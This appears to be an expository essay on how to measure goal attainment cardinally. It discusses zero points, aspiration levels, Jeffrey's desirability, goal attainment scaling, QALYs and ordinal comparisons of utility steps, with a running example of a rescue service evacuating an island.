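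We can tell from people's choices that they treat some outcome as neutral, but which outcome can depend on how someone describes the options. On the curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their data, a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of winning $200, and a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. Suppose someone receives $200 and then has to choose between these losses. If she thinks of the $200 as hers, she finds keeping $100 for certain as good as a 36% chance of keeping all $200, but if she thinks of the same amounts as gains, she requires a 71% chance.

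B is a gain of 70 people compared with leaving everybody on the island, but a loss of 30 compared with the day before the emergency, when all 100 were safe. A service that counted losses double might choose different plans depending on which reference point it used, even though its goal and the outcomes were the same. Tversky and Kahneman present their theory as descriptive, not normative, and their results don't imply that a goal's zero is whatever reference point a person happens to have in mind. The status quo is a suitable zero only for a goal that is about change, such as leaving nobody worse off than before.

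### Aspiration levels

People may also judge outcomes by whether they reach a target. Davies, in *Rethinking Risk*, discusses Lola Lopes's proposal that people want, among other things, to maximise their chance of reaching an aspiration level. For example, if a poor farmer cannot grow enough safe crops to live on, he may sensibly plant a risky cash crop, since only that gives him a chance of surviving.

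Suppose the rescue service uses an aspiration level as its zero and counts shortfalls double. On its ruler, outcomes A, B, C and D have the values 0, 0.6, 0.85 and 1. It must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of A.

| Outcome at zero | B for certain | 70% chance of D, otherwise A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | gamble |
| B | 0 | −0.08 | B |
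| C | −0.5 | −0.405 | gamble |
| D | −0.8 | −0.6 | gamble |

Every outcome has the same weight per unit if the zero is at A, where no outcome counts as a shortfall, or at D, where none counts as a gain. The service then chooses as it would by expected value. If the zero is at B, the gamble risks a shortfall and the sure option does not, so the extra weight on shortfalls determines the choice.

Davies considers three natural aspiration levels: what a person needs to survive, the status quo, and what comparable people achieve. The survival level comes closest to being a matter of fact, because it depends on facts about food and bodies, but it makes no difference to people who are in no danger of falling below it. Davies sees no particular normative justification for using the status quo, and the level set by comparable people depends on whom we choose for comparison. He concludes that any single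 level has an "essential arbitrariness".

His remedy is to treat every level as an aspiration level. On the island, we could give the weights 3, 2 and 1 to reaching B, C and D. A plan's score is then

3 × (chance of B or better) + 2 × (chance of C or better) + 1 × (chance of D)

This is the expected value of a measure that assigns 0 to A, 3 to B, 5 to C and 6 to D. No level is special any more, and moving the zero of the new measure changes nothing.

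The zero of the original measure might still matter, since we have to know which weight belongs to which level. Davies removes this dependence too. He assumes that adding the same amount to every result of a gamble multiplies its risk by a factor that depends only on the amount added. If lower levels also matter more than higher ones, each value u becomes

(1 − e^(−ρu)) / ρ

where ρ is a positive number that expresses dislike of risk. Replacing u with u + k multiplies every e^(−ρu) by the same number, e^(−ρk), so the ranking of gambles stays the same. His theory therefore does not supply a zero, but makes one unnecessary. It can do so only because of the assumption about adding the same amount to every result, which Ruth's way of averaging square roots violates.

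### Nobody evacuated

For a rescue service, the most obvious zero is an outcome in which it achieves nothing. The number of people evacuated has a natural zero, as length does. If the only goal is to get people off the island, an outcome in which nobody gets off is also a good candidate for the zero of the goal measure.

This zero depends on what the goal includes. In the earlier outcome that was worse than A, the service evacuates nobody and also loses a boat's crew. If the goal includes the crew's safety, A attains something, because the crew survive. We would then have to look for the zero at a worse outcome, and there may be no worst one. More people can always die, for instance if the boats carry disease to the mainland. Goals of preventing harm often have a natural best outcome but no natural worst one. For these goals, we can measure how far an outcome falls short of complete success.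 Zero then means no harm, and we can meaningfully say that one outcome falls short by twice as much as another.

Suppose, however, that the goal concerns only the islanders, so that A is the true zero. This still doesn't determine the value of evacuating each further person. The following measures all give evacuating no one the value 0 and evacuating everyone the value 1.

| Measure | 25 people | 100 people | How many times as good is evacuating 100 as evacuating 25? |
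|---|---|---|---|
| square roots of the headcounts | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| headcounts | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| the service's ruler | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| squares of the headcounts | 0.0625 | 1 | 16 |

Even with a meaningful zero, whether evacuating 100 people is four times as good as evacuating 25 depends on how much value each additional person adds. A zero turns an interval measure into a ratio measure, but it cannot give a ranking the equal units that an interval measure needs. Reading "we evacuated half of them" as "we half attained our goal" assumes that each person adds the same amount, which is easy to overlook because a headcount has a natural zero.

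### Feeling neither good nor bad

When the goal is someone's welfare, that person may be able to tell us where the zero is. Ng (1997), in *A case for happiness, cardinalism, and interpersonal comparability*, writes, "When I am neither enjoying nor suffering, my welfare is zero." He concludes that only the unit is a convention, which makes his welfare a ratio measure. He also thinks that everybody can recognise this zero, including the economists who deny it.

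Ng supports his position with an example. Anyone would prefer their present situation to the same situation plus an ant bite, and would prefer the ant bite to being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. He argues that the first preference is surely weaker than the second. The example convincingly supports an interval measure, because it compares the sizes of two differences, which don't change when we move the zero. Ng's claim about the zero therefore rests on introspection alone.

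For a single feeling, introspection may be enough to find the zero, since most people can tell pleasure from pain. Finding it is harder when someone enjoys a good meal with a toothache. Her welfare is zero if the pleasure exactly balances the pain, so she must compare the sizes of two different feelings. She might imagine that she could skip the hour, as if under an anaesthetic, and ask whether she would want to. If she doesn't care either way, it is reasonable to put that hour at zero.

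Of the candidate zeros so far, Ng's has the best claim to be discovered rather than chosen. But it is a zero for how a person feels, the point of neither enjoying nor suffering, and it doesn't automatically carry over to other goals. A rescue service that aims to get people to safety has no such feeling to set its zero by, and its goal may be far from attained even when everybody on the island feels well.

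### When one more makes no difference

The question about skipping an hour can be asked about anything that we can add to a list: another year of life, another person or another project. If adding an item at some level makes the whole neither better nor worse, that level is the right zero for sums with different numbers of terms. Write c for this neutral level. An item attained at level u contributes u − c, so a list with attainments u₁ to uₙ is worth

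(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

In the earlier example, a single goal at 5 is worth 5 − c, and two goals at 3 and 1 are worth 4 − 2c. The single goal is better if c is above −1, and the pair is better if c is below −1. Adding 2 to every number reversed the result because it raised the values but not the neutral level c. If we also add 2 to c, every difference u − c stays the same, and so does the choice.

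We can find c from a ranking, much as we found the value of B, provided that the ranking includes lists of different lengths. Suppose a charity is running one project at level 5 and can add a second. If it would rather not add one at level 1, is indifferent at level 2, and would like to add one at level 3, then c is 2. We may also find that no such zero exists. Someone who judges a list by its average thinks that adding a project at level 5 makes no difference if the list's average is 5, and that adding one at level 2 makes no difference if the average is 2, so her neutral level depends on what else is on the list. She doesn't need a fixed zero, however, because a shift raises every average by the same amount. If every level rises by 2, the single goal's average goes from 5 to 7 and the pair's from 2 to 4, so the single goal still ranks higher.

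This neutral level may differ from Ng's. Suppose a person thinks that a year is worth adding to her life only if it is clearly enjoyable, at a level above 1 on a scale whose zero is a year of neither enjoyment nor suffering. In her view, three more years at 0.5 make her life worse by 1.5, although she would enjoy each of them slightly. Someone who thinks that any enjoyment makes a year worth adding would say that they make it better by 1.5. The two can agree about how the years feel and still disagree about what makes a life go better, so we cannot settle the disagreement by looking more closely at the feelings. The level at which one more item makes no difference therefore depends on the particular goal, and we can find it once the person has decided how to compare lists of different lengths.

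### The value of what is already certain

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a zero that any chooser with beliefs and preferences can use. In his theory, both acts and outcomes are propositions, and the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that Jeffrey gave the value 0 to a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "either everybody will get off the island or somebody won't". Learning it would be no news, so good news has a positive value and bad news a negative one.

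The zero is therefore the average value of what the chooser currently expects. If the service thinks A and D each have a 50% chance, and D is worth 1 more than A, then D is worth 0.5 and A is worth −0.5. If the forecast improves to a 90% chance of D, D is worth only 0.1 and A is worth −0.9. Once everybody is safe and the service knows it, D is worth 0, even though the goal is fully attained.

Schwarz notes that when the chooser learns something, we can either keep the values of the fully described outcomes or keep assigning zero to whatever is certain, but in general not both. He recounts an argument by Richard Bradley for moving the zero. Suppose two independent pieces of good fortune are worth $5 each to you. If you already have the first, you should pay $5 for the second, not $10, so we should subtract the value of what you already have. But if we ask how happy you would be to learn that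 you had the second as well as the first, the answer seems to be the value of both together. Schwarz thinks that arguing over which is correct is like arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit, and he recommends keeping to one scale.

This is right for comparing expected values, because both scales give the same ranking. It would be wrong for a rule that doubles losses, because what counts as a loss would change with every forecast. Jeffrey's zero is precise once we know the chooser's beliefs, but it separates good news from bad news, and hardly attaining a goal can still be good news.

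In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preference ranking may not determine the value of every proposition, even after we choose a zero and a unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unless the person's preferences are unbounded, the same ranking may fit several sets of probabilities and values, and these sets may even differ on which of two propositions is more probable. We then need more information to determine the values, for example about which propositions the person thinks are more likely.

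### Setting the worst to 0 and the best to 1

These proposals all differ from the common practice of giving the worst outcome on a list the value 0 and the best the value 1. We did this with A and D to fix a scale, and that scale depends on which outcomes we listed.

Suppose we add the loss of a boat's crew to the list. On the scale derived from gambles, this had the value −0.25. To make it 0 while keeping D at 1, we add 0.25 to every value and divide by 1.25.

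| Outcome | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| A, and a boat's crew lost | −0.25 | 0 |
| A: nobody evacuated | 0 | 0.2 |
| B: 70 people evacuated | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| C: 90 people evacuated | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| D: all 100 evacuated | 1 | 1 |

Every number has changed except the 1 we held fixed, and that would change too if we added an outcome better than D. Choices based on expected utility stay the same, because only the zero and the unit have changed. But if we had reported that B "attains 75% of the goal", we would now have to report 80%, although neither B nor the goal has changed. If we multiplied this measure by another, or used it in a sum with a varying number of terms, the extra outcome could also change our choice, even if no plan could lead to that outcome.

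### Comparing two people

Worst-to-best scaling puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it look more useful for combining the preferences of several people. But it gives everyone the same distance between worst and best, however much that distance matters to them. As we saw in the holiday example, two people can have identical preferences between gambles even when the outcomes matter much more to one of them.

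Suppose two people each give Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, and one of them can go to Cardiff while the other goes to Bangkok. On these scales, the total is 1.75 whoever goes to Cardiff. If the first person's differences between cities are ten times as large as the second person's, the total is 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 when she goes to Cardiff and 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 when she goes to Bangkok.

The scaling also makes the result depend on options nobody wants. Ines and Tom are choosing a holiday together and sum their scaled values. They then add a cruise to the list. Ines likes it no better than Nice, her least favourite destination. Tom gets badly seasick, so the cruise would have the value −4 on his old scale.

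| Holiday | Ines | Tom | Total | Tom after adding the cruise | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Malmö | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Nice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cruise | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Considering the cruise changes the winner from Malmö to Lisbon, even though neither of them has changed their mind about any of the original destinations. This happens because including the cruise shrinks the differences between Tom's scores for those destinations to a fifth of their size.

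Giving each person equal influence, as a vote does, is a fair way to share power, and it can be a good reason to use the scaling for a joint decision. But it provides no evidence that Ines's best holiday improves on her worst by as much as Tom's does. The scaling also doesn't give them equal influence over the choice among the holidays they might actually take, because the cruise leaves Tom with much less.

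The same thing happens when one person scales two goals from 0 to 1 and adds them. But she can say how much of one goal she would give up for more of the other, and these trade-offs provide a common unit, as they did for the service's two islands. Ines and Tom each have their own trade-offs, but neither set covers both people's welfare. To compare their units, somebody has to judge how much one change matters to Ines compared with how much another matters to Tom. Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in pleasure would give them a common unit only if we assumed it matters equally to everyone.

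A meaningful zero for each person doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Ng is right, so that Ines and Tom can each recognise a welfare of zero. We can still triple all of Ines's numbers without changing Tom's. If one option gives Ines 2 and Tom 3, and another gives Ines 1 and Tom 5, the second has the higher sum, 6 against 5. After we triple Ines's numbers, the first has the higher sum, 9 against 8.

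Products behave in the opposite way. They are 6 and 5 at first, 12 and 10 after doubling, and 18 and 15 after tripling, so the first option always wins. As long as all the numbers are positive, ranking options by the product requires a zero for each person but no common unit. Ranking them by the sum does require a common unit, though it needs no zero if every option includes the same people.

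## When is a cardinal measure of goal attainment good enough to use?

A measure is good enough for a particular decision if its likely errors are too small to change the result. The rescue service has two figures for B, 0.6 from comparing steps and 0.75 from comparing gambles. Both are above one half, so plan S (B for certain) has a higher expected utility than plan G (an even chance of D or A), whichever figure is right. A choice between B and a 70% chance of D, with A otherwise, would be harder, because the gamble is better if the figure is 0.6 and B is better if it is 0.75. To judge how large the errors may be, we have to check the measure against several conditions.

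### Six conditions and how to test them

The description of the goal and the outcomes needs to include everything the service cares about, so that no further fact would change how it ranks two outcomes. If the service also wants to keep families together, "70 people evacuated" covers both better and worse outcomes, and two planners who imagine different ones will give B different numbers even though they share a goal. A description can also be too detailed. If every outcome includes the gamble that led to it, as in Pettigrew's reply to Buchak, no answer can conflict with the numbers.

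The service must also be able to go beyond ranking and compare steps, gambles, or gains on one component against losses on another. To check that these comparisons are consistent, we ask more questions than we need to calculate the numbers. We calculated the service's values for B and C from two answers about odds, and a third answer could have contradicted them, as Pia's did. Repeating a question helps to tell a real conflict from a slip. If the service answers 0.74 one week and 0.77 the next, a misfit of 0.02 means little, but a misfit of 0.15 means that the values or the rule behind them are wrong.

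*Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (Gerasimou, 2020) cites a proof by Scott and Suppes (1958) that no finite number of checks on comparisons of steps, known as cancellation conditions, can guarantee suitable values for lists of every length. But any particular list has a finite number of steps to compare, so a computer can search for values that fit all the answers.

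A single interval measure also requires that no part of the goal has absolute priority over the rest. We can test this by asking whether the service would accept smaller and smaller risks to that part in exchange for a gain elsewhere. A service that would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of A to get from B to D probably needs the pair of ordered numbers described earlier. But if it says it would accept no risk to a crew and still sends crews out on exercises, its conduct may show that it does accept some risk.

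Measuring by equal steps requires a fine-grained set of outcomes. With only four outcomes, A, B, C and D, even a complete ranking of the steps between them can leave B's value poorly determined. For example, if A is 0, D is 1, and the steps from largest to smallest are AD, AC, AB, BD, BC and CD, then B can have any value between 0.5 and 1, given a suitable value for C. To test whether the measure is good enough, we can find the highest and lowest values that fit all the answers and check whether both lead to the same decision. If they don't, we can add intermediate outcomes or ask about gambles, since we can vary a probability as finely as we like even when the outcomes are whole numbers of people.

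If a conclusion depends on where the zero is set, the zero needs a stated meaning. A conclusion depends on the zero if adding the same constant to every number can change it. For example, suppose a charity reports a rise from 10 to 20 as a doubling. Adding 100 to both numbers gives a rise from 110 to 120, which is not a doubling, so the charity's claim is meaningless unless 0 stands for something definite, such as no progress at all.

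Lastly, methods that rest on different assumptions should roughly agree. Two questionnaires that both assume expected utility would share its errors. *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure* reports that mental health clients' ratings of how far they had attained their goals did not correlate significantly with how well they adjusted to life in the community. The ratings predicted recidivism only slightly, and therapists' ratings did worse than the clients' own. Such disagreement counts against a measure only if both methods concern the same goal. A client may find the job he wanted and still adjust badly in other ways.

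### Goal attainment scaling

In the 1960s the staff of a mental health centre in Minneapolis had to evaluate the treatment of about 4,000 patients a year, whose problems had little in common. Clinicians objected to rating them all with the same tests. One complaint about a standard personality questionnaire was "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!" In *Goal Attainment Scaling* (1968), Kiresuk and Sherman proposed giving each patient their own scale.

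Before treatment, a clinician or a committee chooses goals for the patient and lists possible outcomes for each. The outcome they consider most likely gets 0, the least favourable −2 and the most favourable +2. For a patient who depends heavily on his mother, the outcomes might range from doing nothing without her approval, through returning to school, to deciding for himself when to consult her. After a fixed period, perhaps a year, someone not involved in the treatment assesses which level he has reached.

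A formula then combines the goals into one number, called a T-score:

T = 50 + 10 × Σwᵢxᵢ / √((1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ(Σwᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the level reached on goal i, wᵢ is the goal's weight, ρ is an average correlation between the goals, and Σ sums over all the goals. If every xᵢ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sum has a mean of 0, and the square root is its standard deviation. T-scores then have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Kiresuk and Sherman thought that ρ could usually be set to about 0.3 without formal justification, and *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome*, a protocol for a clinical study, still uses that figure.

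If a patient has three equally weighted goals and reaches +1, +1 and 0, his score is

T = 50 + 10 × 2 / √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = 50 + 20 / √4.8 ≈ 59.1

His score would be 61.5 with ρ at 0 and 56.7 with ρ at 1. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so weights of 10, 10 and 10 give the same result.

The scale has a zero and a unit, but both are defined in terms of predictions. Zero on a goal means that the patient did as well as expected, so a T-score of 50 doesn't mean that he attained half of anything. Kiresuk and Sherman intended the unit to be about one standard deviation of the predicted outcomes. If the outcomes followed a bell curve, about 38% of similar patients would end at 0, 24% at each of −1 and +1, and 7% at each extreme. A clinic could check those shares to learn how unusual each level is, but not how far each level advances the goal.

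Two patients can therefore make the same progress and get different scores. If each has the single goal of depending less on his mother and each returns to school, the one whose clinician expected this gets 50, and the one whose clinician considered it the best likely result gets 70. Seaberg and Gillespie (1976), in *Goal Attainment Scaling*, object that testing the accuracy of a prediction differs from measuring progress towards a goal. They are right, but the problem is less serious in the original design, where clinicians set the goals before assigning patients to treatments at random, so optimistic and pessimistic predictions would be spread evenly across the treatments. According to Seaberg and Gillespie, later users, including the Minneapolis project, dropped the random assignment. Kiresuk and Sherman themselves advised caution about comparing scores between programmes or over time.

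Even with random assignment, the formula adds up levels as if the steps between them were equal. Seaberg and Gillespie call this assumption "totally unwarranted", both within each goal and across goals, and consider the levels ordinal at best. The assumption can determine which treatment scores higher. Suppose each patient in a trial has one goal, and treatment X brings everyone to +1, while treatment Y brings half the patients to +2 and the other half to −1. The average T-scores are 60 for X and 55 for Y. But if the step from +1 to +2 is three times as large as the others, +2 should count as 4, and the averages become 60 and 65. We can't rank the treatments from the order of the levels alone, because everyone on X reaches at least +1, but only Y brings anyone to +2.

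Some users have responded by requiring equal steps between levels. *Exploring Goal Attainment Scaling Among Occupational Therapy Students* recommends approximately equal intervals and levels that reflect clinically meaningful gradations of improvement. *Use of Goal Attainment Scaling to Measure Educational and Rehabilitation Improvements* describes the stricter practice of varying a single quantity, such as distance or repetitions, by equal amounts. This is better than describing levels only as "better" or "worse than expected", but equal amounts of the quantity don't necessarily represent equal progress toward the goal. If a child's levels are walking 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, and the bathroom is 30 metres away, the step from 20 to 30 metres may matter more than all the others together. It would be better to ask the child or the family which steps matter more, and to move the levels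 until the steps matter equally.

Others defend the scores by their statistical properties. *Goal attainment scaling (GAS) in rehabilitation* (2009) recommends the T-score as a single, normally distributed summary. A commentary, *Goal Attainment Scaling and its relationship with standardized outcome measures*, cites an extensive literature to support the method's sensitivity and reliability, but grants that it faces significant methodological challenges. Neither a normal distribution nor reliability shows that the steps between scores are equal. We can give almost any set of finely graded scores a bell-shaped distribution by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others, and a bare ranking can be perfectly reliable. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues, in *Proposed criteria for appraising Goal Attainment Scales used as outcome measures*, warn that converting loosely written ratings into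 T-scores gives readers the false impression of a standardised interval scale.

Seaberg and Gillespie report an early study in which reliability was modest, with a coefficient of 0.57. About half of the variance came from lasting differences between patients' results and what their clinicians had expected. Errors by the follow-up interviewers accounted for 18%, the choice of goals and levels for 17%, and short-term fluctuations or bias for the rest. Scores were also much higher when clients wrote the scales than when clinicians did.

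Goal attainment scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with changes on the standard personality questionnaire. Garwick, who worked on the Minneapolis project, replied that close agreement shouldn't be expected because the method differs too much from other measures. Seaberg and Gillespie found the case for this unclear. Garwick has a point, since the clinicians had rejected the questionnaire as irrelevant to many patients' goals. But the reply leaves the scores without any independent check, which asking patients to compare the steps could provide.

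Seaberg and Gillespie propose their own alternative, in which clients rate the severity of each problem from 1 to 100 and divide 100 points of importance among their problems. They consider the ratings an interval measure because the instructions tell clients to treat the distances as equal. But that instruction doesn't test whether the distances are equal, and neither did assigning the numbers −2 to +2. Seaberg and Gillespie's formula can also give a lower score to a client who is worse off, although a higher score is supposed to mean a worse state. It multiplies each severity by its importance, adds the products, and divides the sum by 100 and then by the number of problems. A client with one problem of severity 60 therefore scores 60, and a client with three such problems scores only 20.

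Goal attainment scaling also allows weights, and trade-offs can give them a meaning. Weights of 30 and 20 imply that two steps up on the first goal make up for three steps down on the second, and a clinician can ask the patient whether that is true. Kiresuk and Sherman called their weights "very subjective", and Seaberg and Gillespie complained that nobody had specified what "importance" meant. Without the patient's answers, a clinic can still use the levels to record what happened to each goal and to compare treatments by the share of patients who reach each level. Neither use requires equal steps between levels, which are needed only for averages and sums.

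### Quality-adjusted life years

Quality-adjusted life years use a scale on which a year in full health is worth 1 and death is worth 0. Health economists multiply the value of each condition by the time a person spends in it and add the results. Ten years in a condition worth 0.7, followed by five in one worth 0.4, equal 10 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.4 = 9 quality-adjusted life years.

The zero matters here because lives differ in length, and moving the zero can change how sums with different numbers of terms compare. Setting death at 0 puts the zero at the neutral level, because a life with an extra year in a condition worth 0 is neither better nor worse than the same life without that year.

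Two common methods are used to value a health condition on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with the condition for, say, ten years and a treatment that gives her ten healthy years with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. The value of the condition is the p at which she finds the two options equally good. In the time trade-off, she says how many healthy years x would be as good as ten years with the condition, and the value is x/10.

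The methods make different assumptions. Let h be the value of the condition and v(t) the value of t healthy years, and assume that t years with the condition are worth h × v(t). With R as her risk function, the standard gamble gives

h × v(10) = R(p) × v(10), so h = R(p)

and the time trade-off gives

h × v(10) = v(x), so h = v(x) / v(10)

The answer p equals h if she gives probabilities their ordinary weight, and x/10 equals h if each further healthy year is worth as much to her as the one before. The four people below all value the condition at 0.75.

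| Value of t healthy years | Risk function | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to t | R(p) = p | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| proportional to t | R(p) = p² | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| proportional to √t | R(p) = p | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| proportional to √t | R(p) = p² | 0.87 | 0.56 |

In the last row, both answers are wrong, and so is their average, about 0.71. We cannot recover the correct value, 0.75, from the two answers without knowing R or v. The gap between the answers can change how programmes rank. Curing the condition for ten years adds 10 × (1 − h) quality-adjusted life years, which is about 1.3 if h is 0.87 and about 4.4 if h is 0.56. A programme that adds three healthy years of life would therefore rank above the cure if h is 0.87 and below it if h is 0.56.

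One consistency check is to change the length of time. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years with the condition should also find 14 healthy years as good as 20 with it. If she doesn't, perhaps because she could bear the condition for a while but not for decades, no single h fits her answers. But passing this check doesn't show that every healthy year counts equally. With v(t) = √t, the ratio v(7)/v(10) is the same as v(14)/v(20), so the person in the third row would pass. We also need to compare steps, for example by asking whether going from 0 to 5 healthy years is as large an improvement as going from 5 to 10.

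Some people would not give up any time alive or accept any risk of death to cure a mild condition. The time trade-off and the standard gamble then both value the condition at 1, the same as full health, even though these people would rather be cured. They may give length of life absolute priority, or the trades offered may be too large. Asking whether they would give up one day of life, or accept a one-in-a-million risk of death, can help to distinguish these explanations.

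Conditions worse than death require different questions. In the standard gamble, the sure option is now immediate death, and the gamble yields full health with probability p and the condition otherwise. If the two are equally good under expected utility,

p × 1 + (1 − p)h = 0, so h = −p / (1 − p)

The value is −1 when p is 0.5, −9 when it is 0.9 and −19 when it is 0.95. In one form of the time trade-off, immediate death is as good as y years with the condition followed by 10 − y healthy years, so h is −(10 − y)/y, which is −1 if y is five years and −19 if y is six months. Values for conditions better than death lie between 0 and 1, but values for conditions worse than death have no lower limit.

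One such value can dominate an average. If four people value a condition at 0.5 and a fifth answers p = 0.95, which converts to −19, the mean is −3.4. Analysts can avoid this by using −p in place of −p/(1 − p), which keeps every value above −1. The fifth person's value is then −0.95 and the mean is 0.21, which changes the average rating of the condition from worse than death to better than death.

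The change is not a mere change of unit and zero, because it squeezes the negative part of the scale and leaves the positive part alone. It also misdescribes the fifth person, who found the gamble exactly as good as death. On the new scale, the gamble is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.95), or about 0.90. There may be a case for limiting how far one person's answer can move an average, but that is a judgement about fairness between people. (The median, which planners can use instead, is 0.5 either way.)

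### Steps that a ranking already orders

When a measure fails some of the conditions, weaker information may still settle a choice. Baccelli shows that some differences in utility can be compared even on an ordinal measure, although economists often say that such differences mean nothing. The ranking of A, B, C and D implies that the step from A to D is larger than the step from B to C, because it contains that step. The ranking also implies that any improvement is larger than any deterioration.

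Baccelli compares two steps that connect four different outcomes, under each of the 24 ways of ranking those outcomes without ties. The ranking settles which step is larger in 16 cases and leaves it open in eight. In 12 of the 16 settled cases, one step goes up and the other goes down, which makes the comparison nearly trivial. When both steps go in the same direction, the ranking settles only four of 12 cases, those in which one step is nested inside the other.

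The island has 15 pairs of upward steps, counting pairs that share an outcome. Nesting settles nine of them and leaves six open. The open pairs include every pair in which one step starts where the other ends. One of these is AB against BD, which decides between plans S and G.

For choices between gambles, these comparisons add nothing to stochastic dominance. An even chance of B or D has a higher expected utility than an even chance of A or C if u(B) + u(D) is greater than u(A) + u(C). This is equivalent to the step from A to D being larger than the step from B to C. The ranking determines which step is larger, and the first gamble also dominates the second. The same rearrangement works for any two even-chance gambles, so the ranking orders the two steps exactly when one gamble dominates the other or they are equivalent.

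Baccelli's result is more useful for understanding what an interval measure adds. Baccelli proves that the comparisons settled by a ranking already satisfy concatenation, the condition that Samuelson had doubted, along with neutrality, separability and the Archimedean condition. They lack only one property that values for steps must have, which is completeness. But we can never tell from a ranking that one step between outcomes that don't tie equals the next. The only standard sequences a ranking yields consist of tied outcomes, which can't give us a unit.

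Groups may have more use for such comparisons. Social choice theory commonly requires that society's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Baccelli credits Mayston (1974) with pointing out that this discards information contained in ordinal preferences, since a person who ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D has a larger step between A and D than between B and C.

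Gerasimou also compares different people. Each person ranks the steps between items directly, without measuring them. If two people both prefer one item to another, the preferred item should go to the person who ranks the step between them higher. With three people, three items and no ties between steps, some efficient allocation always follows this rule. With four or more, there may be no such allocation, because the comparisons can form a cycle. The rule doesn't require gambles or payments, but it rests on a convention. Like worst-to-best scaling, it depends on what else is on the list and doesn't account for how much the whole list matters to each person.

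### Between a ranking and an interval measure

The economist Michael Mandler pointed out in 2006 that there are levels of measurement between ordinal and interval. He represents what we know about someone's utility as the set of utility functions we allow, so a smaller set means we know more. Concavity is one of his examples of an intermediate level.

For the rescue service, concavity means that each further person evacuated adds no more to the goal than the one before. A ranking isn't enough to establish this, because the headcounts, their square roots and their squares all give the same ranking, but only the first two are concave. Concavity is still a weaker requirement than an interval measure, because taking the square root of a non-negative concave measure changes the ratios of the steps but leaves the measure concave. The service can know that its measure is concave without knowing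 whether b is 0.70 or 0.84.

Concavity can be enough to explain behaviour that economists once explained by measuring utility. If two baskets of goods are equally good and utility is concave, a basket halfway between them is at least as good as either, because

u(½x + ½y) ≥ ½u(x) + ½u(y) = u(x)

It also settles many choices that involve gambles. On any concave measure, evacuating 70 people for certain has at least as high an expected utility as any gamble that evacuates 70 or fewer on average. The service would therefore choose B over a 65% chance of D. At 75% the choice depends on the measure, because the gamble has the higher expected headcount but B has the higher expected square root of headcount.

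A measure of goal attainment can be concave only as a function of a quantity we already have, such as dollars or the number of people evacuated. A list of careers has no such quantity, so we would have to compare the steps from one career to the next directly.

### Deciding from bounds on the measure

If the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to D, then b is above 1/2. Knowing only this is enough to choose plan S over plan G under expected utility. It is also enough for anyone who gives an even chance less than its ordinary weight, but not for a bold chooser.

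Other choices need a more systematic method. Let plan J offer a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A. With the whole distance from A to D set at 1, the steps AB, BC and CD are three positive numbers that add up to 1, and expected utility is a weighted sum of them:

- S is worth AB
- G is worth 0.5 × (AB + BC + CD) = 0.5
- J is worth 0.6 × (AB + BC)

We don't have to try every set of steps that fits what we know. It is enough to try the extreme ones, since all the others are averages of these. If one plan scores higher at every extreme, it scores higher at every average too. (Some extremes give a step the size 0, which the ranking rules out, but the allowed steps can come as close to 0 as we like.)

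| What the service knows | AB | BC | CD | S | G | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB is at least as large as BD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| each person adds no more than the last | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

Given only the comparison of steps, S never scores lower than G, and it scores strictly higher whenever AB is larger than BD. We still can't rank S against J, because J scores higher at the second extreme. Assuming concavity, S scores higher than both G and J at every extreme, so the service can reject J without measuring anything.

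If methods disagree and the service doesn't know whether to trust 0.6 or 0.75, it can keep every value from 0.6 to 0.75, as it did when its preferences were incomplete. Under expected utility, a 70% chance of D is then better than B on some of these values and worse on others. The service can choose between this gamble and B without an exact value for B, as long as it knows whether the step from A to B is more than seven thirds as large as the step from B to D.
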